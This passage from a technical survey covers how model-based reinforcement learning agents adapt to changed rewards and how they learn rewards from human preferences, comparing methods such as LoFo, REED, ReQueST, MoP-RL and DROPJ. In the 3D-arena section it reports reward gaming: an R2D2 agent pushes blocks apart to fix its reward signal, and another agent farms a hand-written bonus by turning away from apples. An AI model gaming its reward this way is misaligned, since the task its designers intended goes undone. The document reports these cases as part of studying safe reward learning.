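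PlaNet plans without a value function, so a new reward should take effect at its next action. It failed because its reward predictions, like those of DreamerV2, were wrong, and searching with wrong rewards gives wrong plans.

When DreamerV2 kept its old data, the buffer still held many records of T1 giving 4, and the reward model overestimated T1. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports a later run of the same test in which the model predicted about 2.5 when the true reward was 1. That is the average of the old and new rewards, as if half the records were out of date. When DreamerV2 started with a cleared buffer, it predicted T1 correctly but lost its predictions for everything else, including the reward of 2 at T2. This is catastrophic forgetting. The new data came only from the zone, and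 a neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on one region overwrites what it learned about others.

An agent with a learned reward can avoid part of this problem. In the LoCA test, the agent's only information about reward is the number stored with each step, and it cannot tell which numbers are out of date. An agent like PEBBLE relabels its buffer, so no outdated rewards remain there. Relabelling does not fix values that the agent never recomputes or predictions that assume the old policy.

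Old comparisons can bring back a similar problem. PEBBLE fits its reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. If a person has changed their mind about the left exit, the old comparisons still favour it, and the reward model will settle somewhere between the two opinions. Discarding all the old comparisons would leave no data on what the right exit is worth.

### Forgetting only what has changed

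An ordinary buffer drops its oldest record when it is full. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' buffer, called LoFo for "local forgetting", drops the oldest record among those close to the new one. When the agent sees T1 give a reward of 1, the buffer drops old records of T1 giving 4 but keeps records from the other end of the environment.

This requires a measure of how close two states are. Before the main training, the agent takes random actions and trains a network to map states to points, so that states one action apart end up close together. The network then stays fixed. If the buffer already holds the maximum number of states within a set distance of a new state, it drops the oldest of them.

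The researchers tested a simple agent that trains its values on a neural network model. It adapted on both tasks they tried when it used the LoFo buffer, but not with ordinary buffers. The LoFo buffer also needed far fewer records, about 25,600 in a small grid world compared with 1.8 million for the best ordinary buffer. The two largest ordinary buffers reached nearly the best return for a while, but their performance fell as the old records from outside the zone dropped out.

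PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so the researchers couldn't delete single records. They kept the sequences and blanked out only the outdated rewards, which the reward model skipped in training. Both agents adapted, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 for T1.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that their tasks are easy to explore and short, with the arm needing about 25 actions to reach a goal. Over longer distances, the agent would also need better planning to propagate the new reward to distant states.

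In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) instead split the data and the model into parts. Their agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own output layer for predicting reward, on top of a shared network. In every run it found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit, the agent clears the old records for that group and retrains only that group's output layer, keeping the rest of the model, including the dynamics, frozen. Standard PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed the test again. The agents with separate output layers passed, and adapted much faster than those with the LoFo buffer. They also passed when the rewards were noisy and when the floor near T1 became slippery after the change.

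Grouping states by reward works here because the rewards take only a few values. A reward model fitted to preference comparisons gives every state a continuous score, and a new batch of comparisons usually shifts many scores at once. This would make it hard to tell which output layer to retrain.

Recent work on changing dynamics recommends discarding old transitions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) describes a pendulum whose motor suddenly weakens. A model trained on all past data stayed biased towards the strong motor, while models trained only on recent data recovered. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors its prediction error and shrinks its buffer when the error indicates that the dynamics have changed. After a reward update, discarding old transitions would be a mistake because they still describe the dynamics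 correctly. An agent therefore needs to track reward errors and dynamics errors separately to know whether to discard old data.

### Models that keep only what predicts value

MuZero mixes reward and dynamics by design, whereas the agents above did so by accident. It trains its model to predict only the rewards, the values and the moves chosen by the search, not the next image or board state. The model's internal states can be anything that helps it make those predictions.

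Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this approach a theory. A model here is a pair of predicted rewards and predicted transitions. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the Bellman update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

with actions drawn from $\pi$ and next states from the transitions. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination of the two. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the models apart. This lets a small model leave out whatever has no effect on value, such as the background of a video game.

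A model error that has no effect on value under one reward can matter a great deal under another. Suppose both exits of the row give 4 at first, so s1 and s5 are each worth 4. Suppose a model is correct except that it predicts a step left from s2 leads to s5 instead of s1. The error makes no difference under this reward because s1 and s5 have the same value.

Feedback now lowers the reward for the left exit to 1. At s2, the planner calculates that stepping left leads to s5 and then out of the right exit, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while walking right the whole way is worth 0.9³ × 4 = 2.92. It therefore steps left and lands in s1. There, exiting gives 1 and stepping back to s2 appears to be worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, so it steps back and repeats the loop forever. An ordinary dynamics model would never have contained this mistake, because every step left from s2 led to s1.

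Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as more policies and functions come in, until only the true model is left. With known rewards, $m$ sufficiently different policies and $k$ independent functions, the number of dimensions in which the transition model can still vary is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. An environment with five states and two actions has 40 free transition probabilities. With the two policies "always left" and "always right", the bound is 50 − 10$k$. A single value function leaves it at 40, and five independent ones bring it to zero. An agent that has trained under many different rewards should therefore have a more faithful model than one that has known only one.

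The same reasoning applies to model-free agents. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves conditions on the goals and rewards under which an agent's action values determine the dynamics uniquely. Its method holds the action values fixed and adjusts a candidate dynamics model until it is consistent with them. So a model-free agent trained to reach enough different goals has in effect stored the dynamics, although extracting them takes work. Training on one reward generally isn't enough for an agent to do this.

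In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on two control tasks and the video game Breakout, then tested how accurately the learned models predicted the return of various policies. The errors grew as the policies moved away from the one that had collected the data, which limited how much planning could improve on existing behaviour. MuZero still plays well because its policy network steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is accurate. After a reward update, this bias would hinder the agent, because the old reward favoured those familiar actions.

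Models trained to predict next states also become less accurate away from their training data. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a model to compare candidate actions. Late in training, the agreement rate for the comparisons with the largest predicted differences was 53–64% with a frozen model and 88–93% with one that kept learning from the policy's new experience. These figures come from one random seed. A reward update that sends the agent somewhere new will have a similar effect, so an agent shouldn't freeze its dynamics model just because the physics hasn't changed.

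### Why researchers mix them on purpose

Even if a reward-free dynamics model adapts better, there is a reason to use reward in training the model: a more accurate model often doesn't produce a better policy. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem, called objective mismatch, to the two training objectives. The model learns to predict transitions and the policy learns to collect reward, so nothing directs the model's limited capacity to the transitions that matter for reward.

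Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to fix objective mismatch, the problem that a model with more accurate predictions doesn't always produce a better policy. Some give more weight to training data that resembles the current policy's behaviour. Others use value equivalence, which trains the model to predict values accurately rather than states, or train the model directly to raise the policy's return. The gains depend on the setting. For example, one value-based loss beat ordinary prediction when the network was small or the state contained distracting variables, but did about equally well when the network was large enough.

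Some of the remedies change the model's predictions outright. One method treats the model and the policy as parts of a single inference problem, and its best model has the form

$$\hat M(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; M(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$$

where $M$ is the true dynamics and $V$ the value of the next state. This model is optimistic. If an action leads equally often to a state worth 4 and a state worth 1, the model predicts the better one with probability $e^4/(e^4+e^1)$, or 95%. During training, an extra term in the policy's reward corrects for the difference between $\hat M$ and $M$. But if a reward update reverses the two values, the model will predict the worse state 95% of the time until it has retrained. A planner that took this model over and gave it a new reward would go badly wrong.

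The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on how often the reward will change. If the reward is fixed and the model is small, it makes sense to model only what affects value. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC agents, which combine value prediction with prediction of the next latent state, substantially outperformed earlier agents on 104 control tasks. If the reward changes after every batch of feedback, the planner can need details after each update that the model has left out.

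### Shaping

Dynamics can enter a reward function without changing anything the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to every reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel in pairs. After discounting, the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect this term, so the best policy stays the same. Engineers use this shaping to give an agent hints on the way to a distant goal.

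The most helpful potential is the value function itself. In the row after the reward update, the state values are 1.31, 1.46, 1.62, 1.80 and 2.00, and using them as potentials gives these rewards:

| Step | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent no longer has to look ahead, because the best action in each state is the one with the higher immediate reward. The shaped reward already contains the results of planning, which depend on the layout of the row.

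This becomes a problem if the layout changes. Suppose someone locks the right exit, so that a step right from s5 leaves the agent where it is. The original reward still leads to the right behavior, which is to walk to the left exit and collect 1. But a reward model that has stored the table above as a function of state and action still gives 0 for pushing against the locked door and a negative number for every step left, so the agent pushes against the door forever.

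The formula itself would have handled the change. Staying in s5 would give 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at each step, or −2 in total, while walking to the left exit would give −1.34. The error comes from replacing the real next state $s'$ with the one the old dynamics led to. Reward models in preference-based systems usually take the current state and action as input, so they can make the same error.

### Learning a reward free of dynamics

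Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a demonstrator's behaviour, and shaping limits what it can find. Suppose the demonstrator chooses actions as a fully trained SAC agent would, with temperature $\alpha$. Each action's probability is then $\pi(a\mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}$, which gives $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Putting this into the Bellman equation gives the reward:

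$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The demonstrations reveal $\pi$ but not $V$. Substituting any function for $V$ gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. In the row of five states, the reward has ten entries, but the policy fixes only five numbers, one probability per state. The other five remain free no matter how much behaviour we observe.

*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that demonstrations under the same reward but with sufficiently different dynamics, or a different discount, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the row, watching the demonstrator once with the right exit open and once with it locked would help, because the shaping terms that fit one case would usually not fit the other.

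Fu, Luo and Levine tried to remove the shaping within a single environment, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and trains the agent to pass as the demonstrator. The classifier has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

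The network $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping, which leaves the reward in $g$. It matters that $g$ depends only on the state, because a shaping term depends on where an action leads, and a function that doesn't receive the action can't reproduce it. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected.

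To test it, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new agent in another. They moved the opening in a maze to the other side in one test and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot in the other. Rewards that could depend on the action failed in both. In the maze, an agent trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The damaged robot also learned to walk with the state-only reward, but it scored less than half as much as it did when trained on the true reward.

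Restricting the reward to depend only on the state means it can't penalise effort or rough handling, which depend on the action. The proof also doesn't apply when transitions are random.

### What comparisons reveal

Preference comparisons contain information that behaviour doesn't. The Bradley-Terry formula compares clips by their summed reward. Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds to this sum the potential of the clip's last state minus that of its first. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour can therefore predict different preferences, and enough comparisons can distinguish them.

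This helps only if people judge clips by the reward collected in them. Take two clips from the row, one moving from s3 to s5 and the other from s3 to s1. Neither reaches an exit, so both sums are 0 and the formula gives each clip an even chance of being preferred. A person who knows that the right exit gives more reward will probably choose the first clip every time. To fit these answers, the reward model has to reward moving right. The judges who rewarded progress in Enduro probably had a similar effect on the reward model.

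The reward model isn't guaranteed to learn those points in the potential-based form that makes shaping safe. It might give a reward of 1 for stepping right from s4 to s5 and nothing for stepping back. An agent in s4 that walks back and forth would collect 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, which is 5.26, while stepping right and leaving gives only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. With potential-based shaping, the step back would lose more reward than the step forward gained. More comparisons of the agent's current behaviour would expose the loop, but each takes a person's time.

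### Putting dynamics into the reward model on purpose

Knowing the dynamics can also help a reward model make better use of few comparisons. In REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), Metcalf and colleagues trained part of the reward model to predict the next state. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two. From the combined encoding, a simple extra layer predicts the encoding of the next state, and a single linear layer predicts the reward. Only the reward step requires comparisons. Two actions with similar outcomes end up with similar encodings, so a judgement about one carries over to the other.

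The distillation objective trains the model to make the predicted encoding point in the same direction as the actual one. The contrastive objective trains it to pick out the true next state from among other states. The scores are averaged over ten runs and are again fractions of SAC's return with the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | With REED, distillation | With REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
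| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 |
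| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |

REED helps most when there are few labels. On Walker-walk and Cheetah-run, REED with 50 comparisons achieved most of the performance that PEBBLE reached with 500. The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and the contrastive version was no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk with 50 comparisons. On that task, PEBBLE's successor MRN beat both versions with a score of 0.83. The distillation version collapsed on the robot-arm tasks because successive states look almost the same, so a constant encoding satisfies its objective.

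To test whether any extra training task would improve the networks, Metcalf and colleagues also tried one unrelated to dynamics, based on altered copies of the camera images. With 50 comparisons on Walker-walk, it made almost no difference (5.6% of the true-reward score, against 5.5% without it). REED also kept its advantage when the simulated teachers made mistakes. Averaged over several tasks and four kinds of teacher, three of them imperfect, its contrastive version scored 0.68 and PEBBLE scored 0.53.

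Shaping adds a value function to the reward, whereas REED uses the dynamics to give the reward model better features, and the comparisons still determine which features count as good. REED therefore has no built-in preference for the routes that were best under the old layout. But its encoding does depend on each action still leading where it used to. If the right exit were locked, the encoding of a step right from s5 would still represent leaving the row, and the reward model would keep scoring it as an exit until the encoder had retrained on new transitions. That retraining needs no human labels, so it takes much less human effort than correcting a shaped reward with new comparisons.

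## Learning the reward from imagined behaviour

REED uses the dynamics to learn more from each comparison. A dynamics model can also produce the clips that people judge, including clips of behaviour that no agent has carried out.

PEBBLE collects human preferences only on clips from its replay buffer. In the five-state row, an agent that has always walked left has no clip of leaving by the right exit, so nobody can judge that exit. A dynamics model that predicts the steps correctly can simulate the walk to the right for a person to judge. Simulation also lets people judge behaviour that is too dangerous to try. A car that learns only from real driving has to leave the road before anyone can mark that as bad, but a simulated car can leave the road without hurting anyone.

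### Four kinds of question

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a system that learns a reward from imagined behaviour. It first collects transitions without user feedback and uses them to train a dynamics model and a model of likely starting states. It then constructs clips from scratch and asks the user to label every step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four classifiers, which together form the reward model, learn from these labels. The system repeats this with new clips until the user is satisfied. An agent starts to act only after that, by planning with the dynamics model and the reward model.

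Each label stands for a fixed reward. In one task, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that the classifiers rate as 80% likely to be neutral and 20% likely to be unsafe therefore has a predicted reward of −2.

In every round the system makes one clip for each of four objectives. The last column describes the clips it made in a racing game.

| Objective | Purpose | Clip in the racing game |
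|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | get labels where the classifiers disagree | the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good | the car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | add unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data | the car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novel | cover behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | the car stands still |

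For one step, the uncertainty objective compares each classifier's prediction $p_i$ with the average prediction $\bar p$ of all $m$ classifiers:

$$J_u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two predictions are. $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose two classifiers give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and two give it 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each classifier's own entropy is 0.47, so the objective is the difference, 0.53. If all four give 50%, the objective is 0. The step may be a borderline case, and another label on it would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

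An optimiser that only maximises such an objective can produce clips that make no sense. ReQueST therefore adds a penalty for unrealistic clips. The clip $\tau$ it shows the user is the one that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

where $J$ is one of the four objectives, $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the probability that the learned models give to the clip, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of realism. In the row, a clip might jump from s1 straight to s5. If the dynamics model gives that jump a probability of 0.001, its logarithm is −6.9, compared with −0.1 for an ordinary step with a probability of 0.9. At $\lambda = 1$, the jump has to raise the objective by 6.8 to be worth including. At $\lambda = 0$ it costs nothing. At the opposite extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as $\lambda = \infty$, the optimiser chooses only the actions and every state comes from the dynamics model.

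The best setting depended on the task. In the racing game, where the user sees images, the optimised clips were incomprehensible even at high values of $\lambda$. Starting each clip from a recorded state and using $\lambda = \infty$ fixed this.

### The trap that the agent never visited

The clearest result comes from a navigation task on a square map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, and in the upper right corner during the test, with the trap between it and the goal. Two comparison agents asked for feedback only on real behaviour in the training environment. One followed the current reward model and the other moved at random.

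ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison agents' reward models recognised none of them. Those agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time and never completed the task.

ReQueST also corrected an extrapolation error. In the few imperfect demonstrations it started from, the good states lay further up and to the right than the neutral ones, so the reward model at first gave its highest scores to the far upper right corner, well past the goal. Clips generated for high predicted reward went straight to that corner, and the user labelled them neutral. After a few more rounds, new clips of this kind clustered inside the goal.

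This experiment is weaker evidence for learned dynamics models than it looks. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics for this task by hand, with the next position equal to the old one plus the chosen movement and some noise. Each clip was a single step and $\lambda$ was 0, so the optimiser could put the agent anywhere, and the user was in effect labelling individual positions. They also chose a test starting position where an agent trained on real behaviour would meet a danger it had never seen. When the agent started from the same place in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison agents and sometimes did worse.

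The racing game is a better test of the idea, because the system had to learn the dynamics from images and the test conditions were the same as in training. ReQueST still beat both comparison agents, mostly because those agents' clips were repetitive and seldom showed the car off the road. Removing the low-reward objective lowered ReQueST's performance the most. But the user was a program in every experiment, so no person had to interpret blurred images.

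### Human raters in a 3D arena

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with paid contractors and a first-person view of a 3D arena. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off.

Contractors first explored the arena, with instructions to see as much of it as possible without falling. A dynamics model was then trained on their recordings. A contractor judged 50-step clips generated by the model, using the mouse to draw a curve that gave every moment a value between −1 and 1. The curve rose as the agent got closer to an apple and dropped to −1 near the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For the next 200, the system optimised half for high predicted reward and half for low.

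| Purpose | Data | People | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 15,000 episodes | 20 | 160 hours |
| Reward model, first round | 500 curves | 1 | 8 hours |
| Reward model, second round | 200 curves | 1 | 2 hours |

The dynamics model took 160 of the 170 hours of human time, or 94%. Usually an agent can gather its own data on the dynamics, and people are needed only for the reward. When exploring is dangerous, someone who knows how to stay safe has to gather the dynamics data instead. However, several tasks could share the same dynamics model. If ten tasks in the same arena did so and each needed 10 hours of curves, the average would be 26 hours per task instead of 170.

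The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. R2D2, a model-free agent trained on the true reward, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in total, all caused by the contractors' own mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall and repeated the whole procedure, the agent was about as safe as before, so the agent could learn to avoid the edge from clips that came near it without a fall.

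In another version of the arena, the environment sent the agent its reward through the distance between two blocks. R2D2 pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and it barely did the task. ReQueST's agent planned with the learned reward model, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. It was the only agent that could do the task.

The type of feedback also mattered. With the three labels from the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. The curves let the reward model learn from every approach to an apple.

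But curves that reward closeness also reward standing next to an apple forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The optimised clips maximised the predicted reward without the bonus, so the rater probably had no chance to catch this.

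### Questions from the planner's own candidates

ReQueST finishes its reward model before the agent acts, and it requires a label on every step. MoP-RL, the planning agent that learns from preference comparisons, collects those comparisons while it is acting. Generating the clips takes almost no extra computation, because the cross-entropy planner already simulates many action sequences before each action, and Liu and colleagues save some of these to show to the user.

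At one random moment in each episode, the system keeps a few simulated clips from every round of the search, taken from the best sequences in the last round and the rejected ones in earlier rounds. Clips from the last round alone would be too similar. In the search through the five-state row, all 30 of the best sequences in the third round left by the right exit, so a pair of them would have shown the user the same outcome twice. The rejected sequences from the first round include some that leave by the left exit and some that wander aimlessly.

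The system then asks about the pairs whose answers should reveal the most about the user's reward. It estimates this with an ensemble of reward models, using the same difference of entropies as ReQueST's uncertainty objective, but for the answer to a comparison instead of a step's label. By default, PEBBLE picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50. This includes pairs that every network rates 50:50 because the two clips are equally good, and MoP-RL's formula gives those pairs a score of 0.

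The dynamics model also lets MoP-RL use demonstrations without taking any steps in the environment. MoP-RL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, runs this policy inside the dynamics model with different amounts of random action, and automatically ranks runs with less randomness above runs with more. In the simple maze, MoP-RL with two demonstrations reached a perfect score after 18 training attempts, while MoP-RL without demonstrations scored 0.

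Without demonstrations, MoP-RL needs less data than PEBBLE in that maze only when there are at least six users, if both agents reuse their exploration across users. The table also covers the case where PEBBLE explores again for each user, and the task in which a robot scratches an itch. In the table, $n$ is the number of users.

| Task | MoP-RL, total | PEBBLE, exploring once | PEBBLE, exploring for each user |
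|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | 1,000 + 30$n$ | 150 + 200$n$ | 350$n$ |
| Itch scratching | 2,500 + 8$n$ | 150 + 100$n$ | 250$n$ |

If PEBBLE starts afresh for each user, then in the maze MoP-RL needs less data in total from the fourth user on. For itch scratching, MoP-RL needs less from the 26th user on if PEBBLE explores only once, and from the 11th if PEBBLE explores again for each user. The itch-scratching comparison is too favourable to PEBBLE, because PEBBLE scored worse on that task with the data it had and would have needed more to catch up.

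Liu and colleagues did not test reusing the dynamics model across users. Each experiment had one simulated user, which always answered correctly and skipped pairs whose true rewards were too close. Real users would give some wrong answers, and each would have to make enough comparisons to train their own reward model. The dynamics model reduces the number of steps needed in the environment, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of comparisons.

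### A person at the wheel of the simulator

ReQueST and MoP-RL both rely on an algorithm to find clips worth asking about. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, leave this to a person. Their method, DROPJ, works in four steps:

1. The system trains a dynamics model on recorded driving in a racing game. The team recorded 600 episodes by hand, mostly careful ones with some deliberate mistakes.
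2. A person drives inside the learned simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, and leaves the road on purpose in some of them.
3. The system samples pairs of 20-step clips from these drives. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.
4. A reward model learns from the answers, and the agent plans with it on the real track.

The second step takes five minutes. ReQueST needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds of computing for each 50-step clip on the same game, so the user waited about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model. The time spent answering, shown in the table, is additional. DROS and DROPe are reduced versions of DROPJ that the team built for comparison.

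| Method | Source of clips | Feedback | Answers for the best model | Time answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | optimisation | one label per step | 3,675 | 102 min |
| DROS | person driving | one label per step | 2,205 | 61 min |
| DROPe | person driving | comparisons | 500 | 62 min |
| DROPJ | person driving | comparisons with safety answers | 500 | 66 min |

Over ten test drives per method, DROS collected more reward than ReQueST, although the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). The person's clips also scored higher for diversity, at 25.6 against 14.4. Switching from labels to comparisons brought a clearer gain for the same human time.

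The safety answers change the training labels. In an ordinary comparison, the preferred clip gets a label of 1. DROPJ gives it a 1 only when it is safe and the other clip is unsafe. When both clips are safe, the preferred one gets 0.75, and when both are unsafe, each gets 0.5.

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of preferring a clip equals its label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the prediction matches a label of 0.75 when the preferred clip's summed reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than the other clip's. No finite lead matches a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Without the safety answers, training would push them apart equally strongly whether the preferred clip "took the corner faster" or "stayed off the grass".

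In the conference version of the work, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues report scores for different pairs of labels. The agent earned 10 points for each new patch of road and lost 1 for each step on the grass.

| Label when both clips are safe | Label when one is unsafe | Return | Share of steps on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safety answers) | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
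| 0.9 | 1 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |

The safety answers kept the car off the grass but reduced the return by about 13%, because the car slowed down for turns. A model-free agent trained on the true reward reached a return of about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. DROPJ took no unsafe steps while it learned the reward, not counting the mistakes in the original recordings.

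Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. They show that when a prediction is close to uncertain, the loss has a larger gradient for comparisons that include an unsafe clip. That makes safe driving more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the measured grass rates are better evidence.

On a harder track with potholes and other cars, avoiding one hazard could conflict with avoiding another. The person now named the worst hazard in each pair, and each hazard had its own label. When every label was 1, the agent had some accidents of each kind. Lowering the labels for potholes and cars to 0.98 made it leave the road less but hit more potholes and cars. Lowering only the label for grass to 0.98 led to no collisions with cars and very few potholes hit, but more driving on the grass. Such a small change can matter because a lead of $\ln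 49$, or about 3.9, fits a label of 0.98 exactly, while no finite lead fits a label of 1. Lowering the label for cars also made the agent hit more potholes, because collisions knocked it into them.

These results depend on very few labellers. One person's answers trained the main agents. A second person answered the same kind of question on the simple track, and the resulting agent scored about the same (2,086) and also stayed off the grass. Among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. Similarly, when errors were added artificially, DROPJ still worked with 60% of the answers about safe pairs random, but failed once more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

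Unlike the other systems, DROPJ collects all its feedback at once, so the reward never changes while the agent is learning. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback this way worked badly when the clips came from an untrained agent. Clips from a competent driver who makes deliberate mistakes cover far more of the situations that matter. But DROPJ then has no clips of the finished agent's own behaviour, so it cannot detect an agent that exploits an error in the reward model.

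### When the clips are wrong

All of these methods carry errors from the dynamics model into the reward model. Raters can see some of these errors. In the 3D arena, apples flickered in and out of existence, and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues told raters to draw a 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. A fall that the model renders as a blur therefore gets the same score as an empty floor. Careful explorers also leave the fewest recordings near danger, so the model may produce its worst clips there, where labels matter most. This problem can't have been severe in the arena, since removing the recordings with falls made little difference.

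DROPJ's two labellers could skip pairs of clips. Of 600 pairs, both skipped 172, and at least one skipped 210. Many of these clips were ambiguous, and others showed things the simulator had made up. Skipping keeps bad answers out of the training data, but leaves the reward model without answers for situations the simulator handles badly. The harder track produced more such clips, and the researchers tripled the number of comparisons there, partly to make up for the skipped ones.

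Errors that look realistic are worse, because the person has no reason to skip them. Suppose the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a step left from s2 leads to s5. In one clip, the agent steps left from s2, appears in s5 and leaves by the right exit. In another, it walks from s2 to s4. The person sensibly prefers the first. If the reward model stores one number per state and action, all starting at 0, one training update with step size 1 adds 0.5 to the reward for each step in the first clip and subtracts 0.5 for each step in the second. The reward model now assigns a positive reward to stepping left from s2, which really leads to s1.

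The agent will discover the error in the dynamics the next time it steps left from s2, but the reward model will keep its error because the answer stays in the set of comparisons. Relabelling doesn't help, since it recomputes rewards without changing the judgements. To correct the reward model, the system would have to delete or re-simulate every comparison that used the faulty prediction. A reward model that scores only states is less vulnerable to this problem, because being in s5 is a good sign however the agent got there. The reward model in the 3D arena scored single images, which gave it some of this protection.

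A small error in the simulator doesn't always matter. Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated their experiment with dynamics models trained on fewer than the original 600 recorded episodes. With 25 episodes, the simulator could barely produce a turn, yet DROPJ lost little of its return and still kept mostly off the grass. The reward model had learned to favour staying on the road, and this carried over to turns, which had rarely appeared in its training. With 10 episodes, planning failed.

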